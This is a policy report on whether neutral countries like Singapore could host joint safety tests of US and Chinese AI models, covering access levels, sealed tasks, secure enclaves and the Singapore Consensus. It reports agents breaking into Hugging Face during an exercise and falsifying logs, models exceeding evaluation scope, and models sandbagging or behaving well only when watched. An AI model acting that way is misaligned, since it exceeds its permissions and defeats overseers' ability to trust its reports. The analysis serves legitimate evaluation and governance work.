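# Singapore, Switzerland and other neutral countries as hosts for testing American and Chinese AI models

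## What testing on neutral ground would involve

A neutral host would be a third country where an institution tests American and Chinese AI models on terms that both governments and the companies that built the models accept. No country has that role as of November 2026, but Singapore and Switzerland are among the candidates. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) notes that the United States and China make the world's most powerful models. Neither has much reason to trust the other's claims about how safe its models are. The article also reports that calls for independent evaluations and common standards grew more urgent after a series of AI-driven break-ins during the summer.

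A host counts as neutral here if both Washington and Beijing accept it as neutral. Legal neutrality is not enough if either suspects that the country's testers favour one side, and a country with military ties to one power may still qualify if the other does not object. People disagree about how much a host should do. Some want it to run the tests, some want it to bring scientists together and settle the methods, and others would leave testing to Washington and Beijing.

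### Evaluations and levels of access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Developers and governments examine these models with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do and what a determined user can make it do. To measure how well a model can break into computers, for example, testers might write a hundred tasks that each ask it to find a flaw in a copy of some server software and use that flaw to get in. They give the model a human attacker's tools, let it work inside a closed network and count the tasks it finishes. To learn what the model tends to do, they give it an ordinary job in the same network and watch whether it enters machines it has no permission to touch. To learn what a determined user can make it do, they try to talk it out of its refusals.

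A model that fails a task on the first attempt may finish it on the tenth, or with better tools. The count of completed tasks is therefore a minimum estimate of what the model can do, based on the most that this team got out of it in the time it had.

How much a tester can learn also depends on the level of access. The lowest level is the chat window or programming interface that customers use, which lets a tester check whether the product as sold helps a stranger write attack code. If the model refuses, the tester still doesn't know whether it is capable of writing the code. Finding out requires a version without safeguards, which the developer prepares by switching off the filters around the model or by supplying a variant that was never trained to refuse. The highest level is the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A tester with the weights on its own machines can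 retrain the model and measure how much work it takes to remove the refusals permanently. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model keeps them and decides how much access a tester gets.

Such tests are themselves risky. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July 2026, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Dylan Welch adds in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) that models from Anthropic compromised three other organisations, and that Google's Gemini and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations. A host therefore needs a network that can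 contain the models and must settle who pays if one gets out.

### Who tests now

The American government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The Trump administration also reviews models before their release, a process Welch regards as voluntary in name only. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a looser group of Chinese research institutions, formed in early 2025, that deals with foreign safety institutes on China's behalf.

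Singapore's government-backed AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) researches AI safety and has run joint tests with institutes abroad. The AI Verify Foundation, which a Singapore government agency set up in 2023, develops open testing tools with member companies.

Singapore and the United States both belong to a group of government testers that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the International Network) in December 2025. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Members' government testers can compare methods with one another, but China is not a member.

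### Four agreements

"A test both sides accept" sounds like one thing to agree on. It is at least four.

The tester first needs access to the model, which for a closed model requires the developer's consent and probably its government's as well. The two sides then have to agree on which tasks and tools the test includes, how many attempts it allows, and who sees the answers. Afterwards, they have to accept the result as accurate and agree on what to do about it, whether that is delaying a release, warning the other government or doing nothing.

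Suppose a laboratory in a third country gives one American and one Chinese model the hundred break-in tasks described above. Both developers supply a version without safeguards, and technical staff from both countries have approved the tasks and the scoring in advance. The American model finishes 62 tasks and the Chinese model 55, and nobody disputes the count. Statisticians on both sides also agree that the gap could easily be chance, because with a hundred tasks each, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100), or 7 percentage points. The test therefore shows no clear difference in how good the two models are at breaking into servers.

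Washington now argues that the Chinese model is the more dangerous of the two, because its developer plans to publish the weights and anyone could then remove the safeguards. It wants the weights withheld. Beijing answers that models with equal scores should be treated equally, and that it will accept no limit on the Chinese model that does not also apply to the American one. The laboratory obtained the models, ran an agreed test and produced a result that both governments believe, but they have not agreed on how to use it.

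The governments could agree beforehand on the consequence of a bad score, for instance by promising that any model above 50 tasks stays unreleased until its developer improves the safeguards. But that would be a small treaty commitment, which is much harder to get than a list of tasks. It would also give a company a reason not to submit its model for testing if it expects a bad score to block the release.

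Existing suspicions make it even harder to get models for testing. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one's own model on the output of someone else's. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless. An American developer asked to lend out a version without safeguards will want to know exactly who can send it questions.

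### Four roles for a host

A host can do as little as provide a meeting place, as Singapore has already done for the scientists behind the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety. This role requires none of the four agreements, only that both sides attend.

A host could also draft tasks, scoring rules and a report format for CAISI and its Chinese counterparts to use at home, each on its own country's models. This requires agreement on how to run a test, but the host needs neither the developers' consent nor a secure network because it never handles a model.

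A test operator needs both access to the models and technical capacity, because it obtains the models, runs them on machines it controls and reports the results. Most of the difficulties with access and capacity arise in this role.

The last role, certifier of results, is easy to confuse with that of operator, though a host could do one without the other. Its inspectors might watch American testers examine an American model and Chinese testers examine a Chinese one, then attest that both followed the agreed procedure. This would certify the accuracy of the results. Certifying that a model is safe enough to release would also require a judgment about how much danger is too much, and therefore agreement on consequences.

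### The official dialogue in 2026

The two governments have meanwhile begun to talk about AI directly. President Trump and President Xi have met three times this year, first in Beijing in May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on that visit covers aircraft, beef, rare earths and new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. But Beijing confirmed within days that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Lim and Kok describe the idea as discussed in May but not yet formalised. By July the two sides were planning talks for September, the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

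On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that the dialogue now existed. He said the United States had also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi then came to Washington, and the results appeared in two official texts. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their passages on AI side by side. The American text announces a bilateral channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text is nearly identical, but it keeps the term AI and says the next exchange will be "in November" rather than "by November".

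*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that neither government has explained which incidents would call for using the channel, or what each would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold. The problem of consequences also arises here, even though nobody has to hand over a model.

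Experts disagree about how useful the September agreement is. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system has the advantage of not requiring strategic trust first, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. Earlier hotlines have a poor record, though. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the September results may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows.

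Testing came onto the public agenda on 10 November, in a speech by Bessent to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Looking ahead to the Shenzhen meeting and the new dialogue, he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted from Reuters in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the most relevant statement for a neutral host that any official has made in the dialogue so far, but it is modest. The two governments could exchange practices without either having access to the other's models, and at most the exchange would bring them closer on how to run a test.

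Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions AI in one sentence, where Xi calls for more communication and coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It doesn't mention any exchange on testing or any session of the dialogue. The White House had not released a readout when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared, so the American account comes from what officials said afterwards.

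Trump and Bessent said more than the Chinese text does. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", though in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The same day Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and to rule out autonomous AI for major military actions, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. That is the most specific result anyone has claimed for Shenzhen, but it has nothing to do with testing. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

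The AI passages of the September texts, the reported parts of Bessent's speech and the AI sentence of the Chinese readout mention no third country, whether as tester, author of methods or venue. One three-sided document came out of Shenzhen, a declaration with Russia, but Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) describes it as concerning nuclear risks. The lack of any mention of third countries in the AI texts does not rule out a host, and the dialogue is new enough that it could still pass work to one. Washington's AI policy did affect third countries that week through export rules, which the Commerce Department tightened on 16 November to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. HeadTopics lists Singapore among the five countries to which shipments now need a licence.

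## The case for a neutral host that runs the tests

The argument for making a third country the test operator has four premises:

1. Each power distrusts tests that the other runs.
2. Each would gain from knowing that the other's models are safe.
3. Neither will hand its models to the other.
4. A third party can hold what the two will not share with each other.

If all four premises are true, a host could supply something that both governments want and neither can get at home. But some of the premises are much stronger than others, and the last is the weakest.

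### How strong the premises are

*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) describes the distrust on both sides. Beijing sees an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington puts little trust in a safety pledge that outsiders cannot check, even a sincere one. Dong, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds that when an American model is certified as safe for release, outsiders can hardly tell whether the developer assessed it alone or with other institutions.

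Knowing that the other side's models are safe is valuable partly for commercial reasons. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) expects each country to ban the other's models unless someone can offer security guarantees. Chinese authorities have already told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that allow surveillance, and two committees of the US House of Representatives are investigating the risks of Chinese models. Bans would be expensive because businesses already use these models widely. MacCarthy cites one analyst's estimate that Chinese open-weight models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

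But a test can remove only some of these fears. It cannot show that the other government won't use the model as a weapon, and MacCarthy reports that leaders on both sides fear such attacks. The premise therefore holds for accidents and criminal misuse, but much less for deliberate use by a rival state. Preventing accidents has been reason enough for rivals to help each other before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation.

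Neither side will hand over its closed models, because their weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy. The testers have secrets as well. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a model trained on leaked test questions can score well without having the ability being tested, and that a good question about cyberattacks may itself contain dangerous information. They define the problem using sets. Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other. A developer M and an evaluator E have a mutual privacy problem if P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty, meaning that each needs to know things the other wants to hide. In a test between the United States and China, each country is both developer and evaluator, so both models and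 both sets of tasks need protection, and the host should see as little of them as possible.

The US government already keeps its AI test questions secret. CAISI, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, worked with Scale AI on 600 chemistry questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale withholds the questions so that no model has seen them before its test.

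The US government can already test Chinese open-weight models without permission, but the Chinese government has no such access to closed American models. This may change, since MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. It is also unclear whether the companies would lend their models to a neutral host. In June, the US government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Mythos, Fortune (2026) reported.

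The remaining premise is that a neutral host can hold what neither country will share with the other. This is plausible for a sealed envelope, but much less so for a file that an administrator could copy overnight without leaving a trace. A theft by one employee would be enough to end the arrangement. Most of the technical proposals are designed to need only a weaker premise, that the host can house the machines without being able to read what is on them.

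### Who has argued for it

No government appears to have proposed that a third country test American and Chinese models. The closest official statement, which concerns collaboration rather than testing, comes from Singapore's education minister, Chan Chun Sing. He said at a conference in 2024 that the country wanted to be "a trusted and neutral place" for technology. Asia News Network's *Singapore aims to be a trusted, neutral hub for collaboration* reports that he had challenged a local university to become an institution where American and Chinese models work side by side.

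Researchers have come closer to proposing a neutral testing host. Dong wants third parties to run replicable tests that rivals design jointly and repeat continuously, but mentions scientists in Singapore and Europe only as fellow researchers. MacCarthy wants a neutral technical body to set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors to test every model against those standards. His enforcement plan is less neutral, because the United States would require platforms such as Hugging Face to check that foreign open models had passed American certifications. China might build a similar system or rely on the American one, though Beijing seems unlikely to accept the second option.

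Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose what they call a mutually verified data centre, which could run computations for rival states without exposing their secrets. One of their options for where to put crucial hardware is a neutral centre of this kind. This is the closest proposal to a neutral host, although the paper is about checking compliance with treaties, not routinely testing new models. The full argument for a neutral test operator would combine this data centre with Dong's third-party tests and MacCarthy's common standards, but nobody seems to have made it as a whole.

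### Sealing the tasks

To avoid relying fully on the host, each side commits to its tasks and scoring rules before any model arrives. It writes them into a file and publishes the file's cryptographic hash, a short string that works as a fingerprint, but keeps the file itself. Changing even one comma in the file changes the hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. After the test, anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and confirm that the side has not changed its tasks or scoring rules.

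The test writers can add a long random number to each task before hashing it, so that nobody can guess a short question and check the guess against the hash. If they also hash each task separately, inspectors could pick ten tasks at random after the test, read those and leave the other ninety secret for next time.

Sealing protects against a side that swaps tasks or rewrites the scoring rules after seeing the results. It does not improve bad tasks, and it does not stop a side from leaking its tasks to its own developers before the test, because a hash proves that a file has not changed but cannot show who has read it.

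The method works for models too. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could submit one version for testing and sell another. If the host publishes a hash of the tested weights, anyone can compare it with the hash of an open-weight release. For a closed model, the comparison has to happen inside the developer's data centre, on equipment that outsiders have reason to trust.

Hashing is decades old and routine in software, but no test of a frontier model between rival governments appears to have used it to seal the tasks. The most advanced trial of secret testing so far, described below, used hashes to check the software, not to commit anyone to a set of questions.

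### Double-blind tests in a secure enclave

In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the test items. The model must therefore be run on the test items somewhere that neither side, nor the owner of the building, can inspect. A secure enclave is meant to provide this. It is a protected part of a computer whose processor encrypts everything in working memory with a temporary key that the machine's owner cannot read.

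The enclave also has to prove what software it is running. Its manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates with which anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, build a test on this foundation, in roughly the following steps:

1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it a single privilege, the power to switch the enclave off.
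2. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the result. Both parties compare these hashes with the ones they expect and send nothing unless they match.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the tasks and the code that goes with them.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. It may black out the secret parts of its own, as long as the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
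5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party or parties they chose beforehand.

Trask and colleagues tried this in two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model. In one, the research institute AVERI used unreleased questions from the industry consortium MLCommons on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. In the other, Singapore AISI used its own private questions, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google announced the results in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026).

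In an earlier test in 2024, the British AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined rehearsed the procedure using public biology questions and GPT-2, a small model that anyone could already download. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and the questions were in place. But OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* concedes that the exercise did not reach the main goal of protecting real secrets on both sides.

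The 2026 trial is the best evidence that the approach can work, because it put real secrets into an enclave and one of the testers was a government institute in a country that might become a host. But it still fell short of what Washington and Beijing would need. Google's engineers could not rebuild the model entirely from open-source parts in the time they had, so some of its code went into the enclave without outside inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge requires everyone to trust Google more.

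The model was also small enough to run on a single graphics processor, whereas Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need whole clusters of protected machines. They call Flash Lite "frontier class", but it was the light version of a generation that Google has since replaced. Nobody appears to have published a double-blind test of a model that was among the most capable at the time. The report by Trask and colleagues describes the set-up but gives no scores, so it shows that the procedure ran, but we can learn little from it about how good the measurements were.

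Even a perfect enclave limits what a tester can learn. Question-and-answer tests are easy to run inside it. Tests of whether a model can break into a computer network are harder, because the whole practice network and the attacker's tools would have to run inside the protected machines. The tester also cannot retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed unless the developer approves the code for that.

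### Observers, repeat runs and the report

Cryptography does not secure the room that holds the machines, so observers from both countries could check serial numbers, watch who opens the racks, and confirm that the graders follow the agreed rules. The Chinese observers would probably come from CnAISDA's member research institutions, since the association itself did not appear set up to test frontier models when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined it.

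Observers protect against a host that secretly helps one side, but they also create a new risk, because an engineer who is allowed to inspect a server rack may be able to leave something in it. Bucknall and colleagues, in their study of cooperation between rivals, list hidden backdoors in shared infrastructure among the risks. They also describe how the Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem. A country that was about to be photographed from the air could first inspect the aircraft to make sure it was unarmed and carried only the agreed cameras and sensors, or it could insist on supplying its own aircraft. No frontier model appears to have been tested with official observers from both Washington and Beijing.

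Repeat runs deal with chance and with some kinds of tampering. If testers give a model n tasks and run each one k times, the variance of its average score is about

(V<sub>tasks</sub> + V<sub>runs</sub>/k) / n

where V<sub>tasks</sub> is how much the tasks differ in difficulty for that model and V<sub>runs</sub> is how much its results vary from one attempt to the next on the same task. More runs shrink the second part and leave the first untouched, so a thousand repetitions of an unrepresentative set of tasks will give a very precise unrepresentative score. Repeating part of the test on another machine, with another operator, can also expose a fault in the first one. It will not expose a fault that both machines share. Testers already repeat runs on frontier models as a matter of course. What would be new is for two rival governments to do it together and compare the results.

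The report is the last place where secrets can leak. Attackers could use a full transcript of a successful break-in to carry out another, and competitors could use a detailed account of a model's failures to decide what to work on. The two sides could agree in advance on what the report will contain: the version tested, the number of tasks solved, the margin of error and any departure from the procedure. The software in the 2026 trial supports this by letting the parties choose who receives the output.

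A short report may, however, omit the most important finding. If a model does something alarming that no task was designed to detect, a government that can veto each sentence will be tempted to strike it out. The rule would have to specify before the test who is told about unexpected findings, and neither side could change it afterwards. No joint report of this kind on American and Chinese frontier models appears to exist.

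### An invented test

An invented example illustrates a problem that none of these safeguards removes. Suppose each side supplies 100 tasks, each an ordinary job in a computer network. A model solves a task if it finishes the job without entering any machine it has no permission to use, so a high score counts in the model's favor.

| | American tasks (100) | Chinese tasks (100) | All tasks (200) |
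|---|---|---|---|
| American model | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Chinese model | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| American lead | 20 | −5 | 15 |

The American model leads by 20 percentage points on the American tasks. The standard error of that lead is √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.40 × 0.60/100), or about 7 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The Chinese model leads by 5 points on the Chinese tasks, also with a standard error of about 7 points, so the two models are statistically indistinguishable on those tasks.

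Beijing would reject a test that used only the American tasks, because it would show the Chinese model to be clearly less safe on questions that American officials wrote and the American developer might have seen. Washington would reject a test that used only the Chinese tasks for the same reason, since the American model's seemingly clear lead on the American tasks disappears on the Chinese ones.

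The home advantage is the change in the American lead between the two sets: 20 − (−5) = 25 percentage points. It does not arise because one set is harder, since harder tasks would lower both models' scores and leave the lead where it was. Its standard error combines all four scores:

√(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.50 × 0.50/100) ≈ 0.099

or about 10 points. The advantage is thus two and a half times its standard error, and a plausible range for it runs from roughly 5 to 45 points. (This treats all the results as independent. If both models tend to fail the same difficult tasks, the true error is somewhat smaller.)

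A home advantage does not prove that one side leaked its tasks, because a model may also do better with software, languages and working habits that resemble its training data. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) finds that the United States and China both regard evaluations as necessary but appear to differ in what they focus on. Sealed tasks and enclaves can stop leaks that happen through the test itself, but they do not remove the advantage of familiarity.

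Using all 200 tasks, the obvious compromise, does not show a clear difference between the models. The American model leads by 105 to 90, or 7.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5 points. For a lead of that size to reach two standard errors, each side would have to supply around 175 tasks instead of 100.

Adding more tasks would not solve a deeper problem. The 25 points are the sum of two home advantages, one for each model, and no one can tell from the scores how large each one is. If each model gains 12.5 points at home, the advantages cancel out and the American model really is 7.5 points ahead. If the American model has the whole advantage, it is really 5 points behind, as it is on the Chinese tasks. If the Chinese model has all of it, the American model is really 20 points ahead. Using equal numbers of American and Chinese tasks gives a fair result only if both models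 have the same home advantage.

A third set of tasks, written by the host and unseen by either side, would help to settle this. That supports using a neutral host, but the host would need people who can write good tasks, and both governments would have to believe that the tasks favour neither side.

The incentives reverse in a test of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into servers. A high score counts against a model, so each government has a reason to write tasks that its own model will fail.

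### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Dong warns that models may behave differently when they detect a test. A model might stay within its permissions because it expects to be observed, or it might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, when a high score would lead to restrictions.

Current models show signs of such awareness. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews Google's safety report on its newest model and finds awareness of evaluations "much higher" than before. He considers it unclear how much this affects the results and sees evidence in both directions. In one passage he quotes, the model decides against sabotaging software because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Its developer would want that decision, but the model's reason for it applies only when a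 researcher is watching.

The main danger in comparing two countries' models is that one recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose that, in the invented test, both models solve 80% of the tasks they take for a test and 40% of those they take for real work. If the American model recognises half of the American tasks as tests, it will score 60%. If the Chinese model recognises none of them, it will score 40%. The two would behave identically in real use, and the 20-point lead would come entirely from spotting tests.

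Double-blind testing helps only a little here. It prevents the developer from studying the questions and training the model on them, but the model still reads every task, and a closed environment with no internet connection and invented colleagues may be easier to recognise as a test than an ordinary office network. A dishonest developer could also train its model to behave well in any environment that resembles the host's, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions on a test bench.

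Defenders of a neutral host can reply that CAISI and the companies face this problem too, so it is no reason to prefer their results. That is partly right, but the developer has tools that a host would lack. It can search the training data for material that resembles the test, examine the model's internal activity while it runs, and compare its behavior in the test with records of millions of real conversations. An evaluator who cannot see the weights has to ask the developer for each of these.

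A better reply is to claim less from the test results. A count of successful break-ins is a minimum estimate of a model's ability, whatever the model believed about the situation, because a model that recognises a test can hide an ability but cannot easily fake one. Evidence of good behaviour is much weaker, because a model that recognises the test might behave well only for the test. A host could therefore report with some confidence that a model is dangerous in a particular way, but with much less confidence that it is safe. Repeated tests, with tasks taken from real work and changed each time, would narrow this gap in confidence, which is why Dong argues that verification must be continuous rather than end with a single certificate. But both governments would gain less than the original argument suggested, because it depended on each being able to learn that the other's models are safe.

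### A host that controls the hardware

The other objection is that somebody has to own the machines. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this. An enclave makes cheating very difficult unless the company that runs the computer and the company that made the chip work together against the user, so people can rely on it if they think such collusion is unlikely.

In their trial, Google owned the computer, Intel made the protected processor and NVIDIA made the graphics processor. This arrangement is reasonable for a Singaporean institute that wants to keep its questions out of Google's training data. But all three companies are American, and a Chinese official would assume that Washington could order them to cooperate. Moving the machines to Singapore or Geneva would remove Google from the arrangement, but the chips would still come from Intel and NVIDIA.

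Enclaves also fail for ordinary reasons. The security company Trail of Bits examined the system that WhatsApp uses to process private messages with AI inside enclaves, and found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough that an attacker might have got around the privacy protections. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the system loaded some settings after it had taken the fingerprint of its software. A malicious employee could have used those settings to load hostile code, and the fingerprint would still have matched. WhatsApp could fix the problems once the audit had found them, which is a reason for a host to let hostile experts, both American and Chinese, examine its system first.

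Letting each developer choose the hardware for its own model could reduce the dependence on American chips. A Chinese company could then bring Chinese machines and worry less about its weights being stolen. But the American tasks would have to be loaded onto those machines, and Washington would have to trust a Chinese chip's report of what software it was running. Leaked tasks might be tolerable, since a government can write new ones after each test, while a company cannot take back stolen weights. Doubts about the chip's report would be harder to resolve, and they would make the test result less reliable.

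Checks from outside the chip may help with that. A device on the network cable can record what goes in and out of a machine, and testers can repeat a random sample of the calculations on a different machine to check whether the declared model produced those answers. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot of this kind on a rack of NVIDIA processors, and a second project in which a government-funded team attacks such systems and publishes what it finds, including the failures. Amodo builds this hardware and has an interest in its success. The method could make a false result much harder to produce, but the second machine needs a copy of the weights, which again raises the question of who owns the hardware.

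Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Until then, both sides would need to place some trust in a host, and how much would depend on which models it held. It could begin with open-weight models, whose weights are already public, and closed models that their developers have since replaced. A leak would then do little harm, and both governments could look for faults in the testing procedure, although they would learn nothing about the closed models that worry them most.

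## The case for a host that convenes scientists: the Singapore Consensus

To convene scientists, a country needs guests from both the United States and China and a draft for them to argue over, but it doesn't need access to any model's weights or a data centre that both powers trust. Supporters of this role think a small state does the most good by getting rivals to agree on how to measure the dangers of AI and leaving the measuring to others.

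### Why Singapore convenes

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, compares her country's interest in AI safety to its interest in aircraft safety. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (Teo, 2026), she points out that Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but could not run a busy airport without caring how safely others build and maintain planes. Similarly, Singapore wants to use AI models widely, but the most advanced ones come from elsewhere.

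Teo says in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo, 2026) that Singapore cannot outspend the biggest investors in AI and may never control the frontier, but that small countries can influence norms and standards if they act together. In *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office* (Teo, 2026), she argues that countries already largely agree on principles such as transparency and fairness but lack "standardised evaluation methodologies" that work under different national rules.

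Her colleagues made similar arguments this autumn. Tan Kiat How, senior minister of state in the same ministry, told a forum on ties with China that countries need enough common ground on evaluation and incident reporting "so that competition does not become recklessness" (The Straits Times, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). He does not think they need to regulate AI in the same way. Three days later, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly that scientific cooperation could begin while governments still disagree about how to govern AI. He suggested that countries develop comparable testing methods (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*).

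Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped organise the Singapore meetings, thinks the Paris AI summit in February 2025 left the false impression that people disagree about AI safety, because the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint declaration. He told Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, that companies came to Singapore to share their safety concerns and "don't have to share their secret sauce". He added that rival governments don't want disasters in each other's countries. He hoped that each country would then set its own safety standards for AI and require something like the trials that new drugs must pass. On this view, scientists would work out together what matters, while each country would do its own testing.

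The ministers go further than Tegmark in one respect. In September Singapore signed a declaration by more than 20 leaders that asks companies to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports. The declaration also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could enable verification. Neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. So Singapore's government regards meetings and methods as only the part that can start now. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong took that line in October when he proposed a small pilot for sharing reports of AI incidents. He said he preferred this to "an elaborate new international architecture from the outset", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes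 AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. No minister appears to have said that Singapore should never run the tests itself.

### How the scientists wrote the two editions

The first meeting took place on 26 April 2025. A committee of eight scientists had prepared a draft. Three came from American universities, two from Tsinghua University in Beijing, two from the Mila institute in Montreal and one from Singapore. Their draft drew on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 33 governments, and on research agendas by OpenAI, Anthropic, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and others. More than 100 participants from 11 countries then commented in person and in writing, and the text went through several rounds of changes. The final version came out on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting, which suggests that the draft already contained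 most of it.

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* as a synthesis of points on which diverse researchers broadly agree. They mention no vote or signatures in their account of the process, and the contributors took part as individuals. Each person listed helped with the text but may not agree with every sentence, and their employer may not accept the document.

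The 2025 edition divides research into three areas:

- Risk assessment is about measuring what a model can do and how much harm could follow.
- Development is about specifying the behaviour one wants, building a model that behaves that way and checking that it does.
- Control is about monitoring a model in use and intervening when something goes wrong.

Testing belongs mainly to the first area. Song and colleagues write that current measurements generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and that tests of a model's values can give very different results depending on simple choices in experimental design. They conclude that existing tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. It is useful for scientists from both countries to admit this together, because it gives neither government grounds to treat its own tests as the standard.

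The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, again drew more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) add societal resilience as a fourth area in the edition that followed in July. It covers what society can do when prevention fails, such as patching software faster, reporting incidents across borders and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Bengio and colleagues had treated resilience as part of control in the 2025 edition, but they made it a separate area because a year of growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough.

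They also publish a companion report on AI agents, which sets out ten principles, including that an agent should have only the permissions its task requires and that people must be able to interrupt it. For each principle, the report compares the rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union and describes what developers already do. This is closer to a shared method than anything in the first edition, since a tester could check whether an agent stops when told to. But some principles are less developed than others, and those for groups of agents working together still depend on unfinished research.

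### What rivals can afford to share

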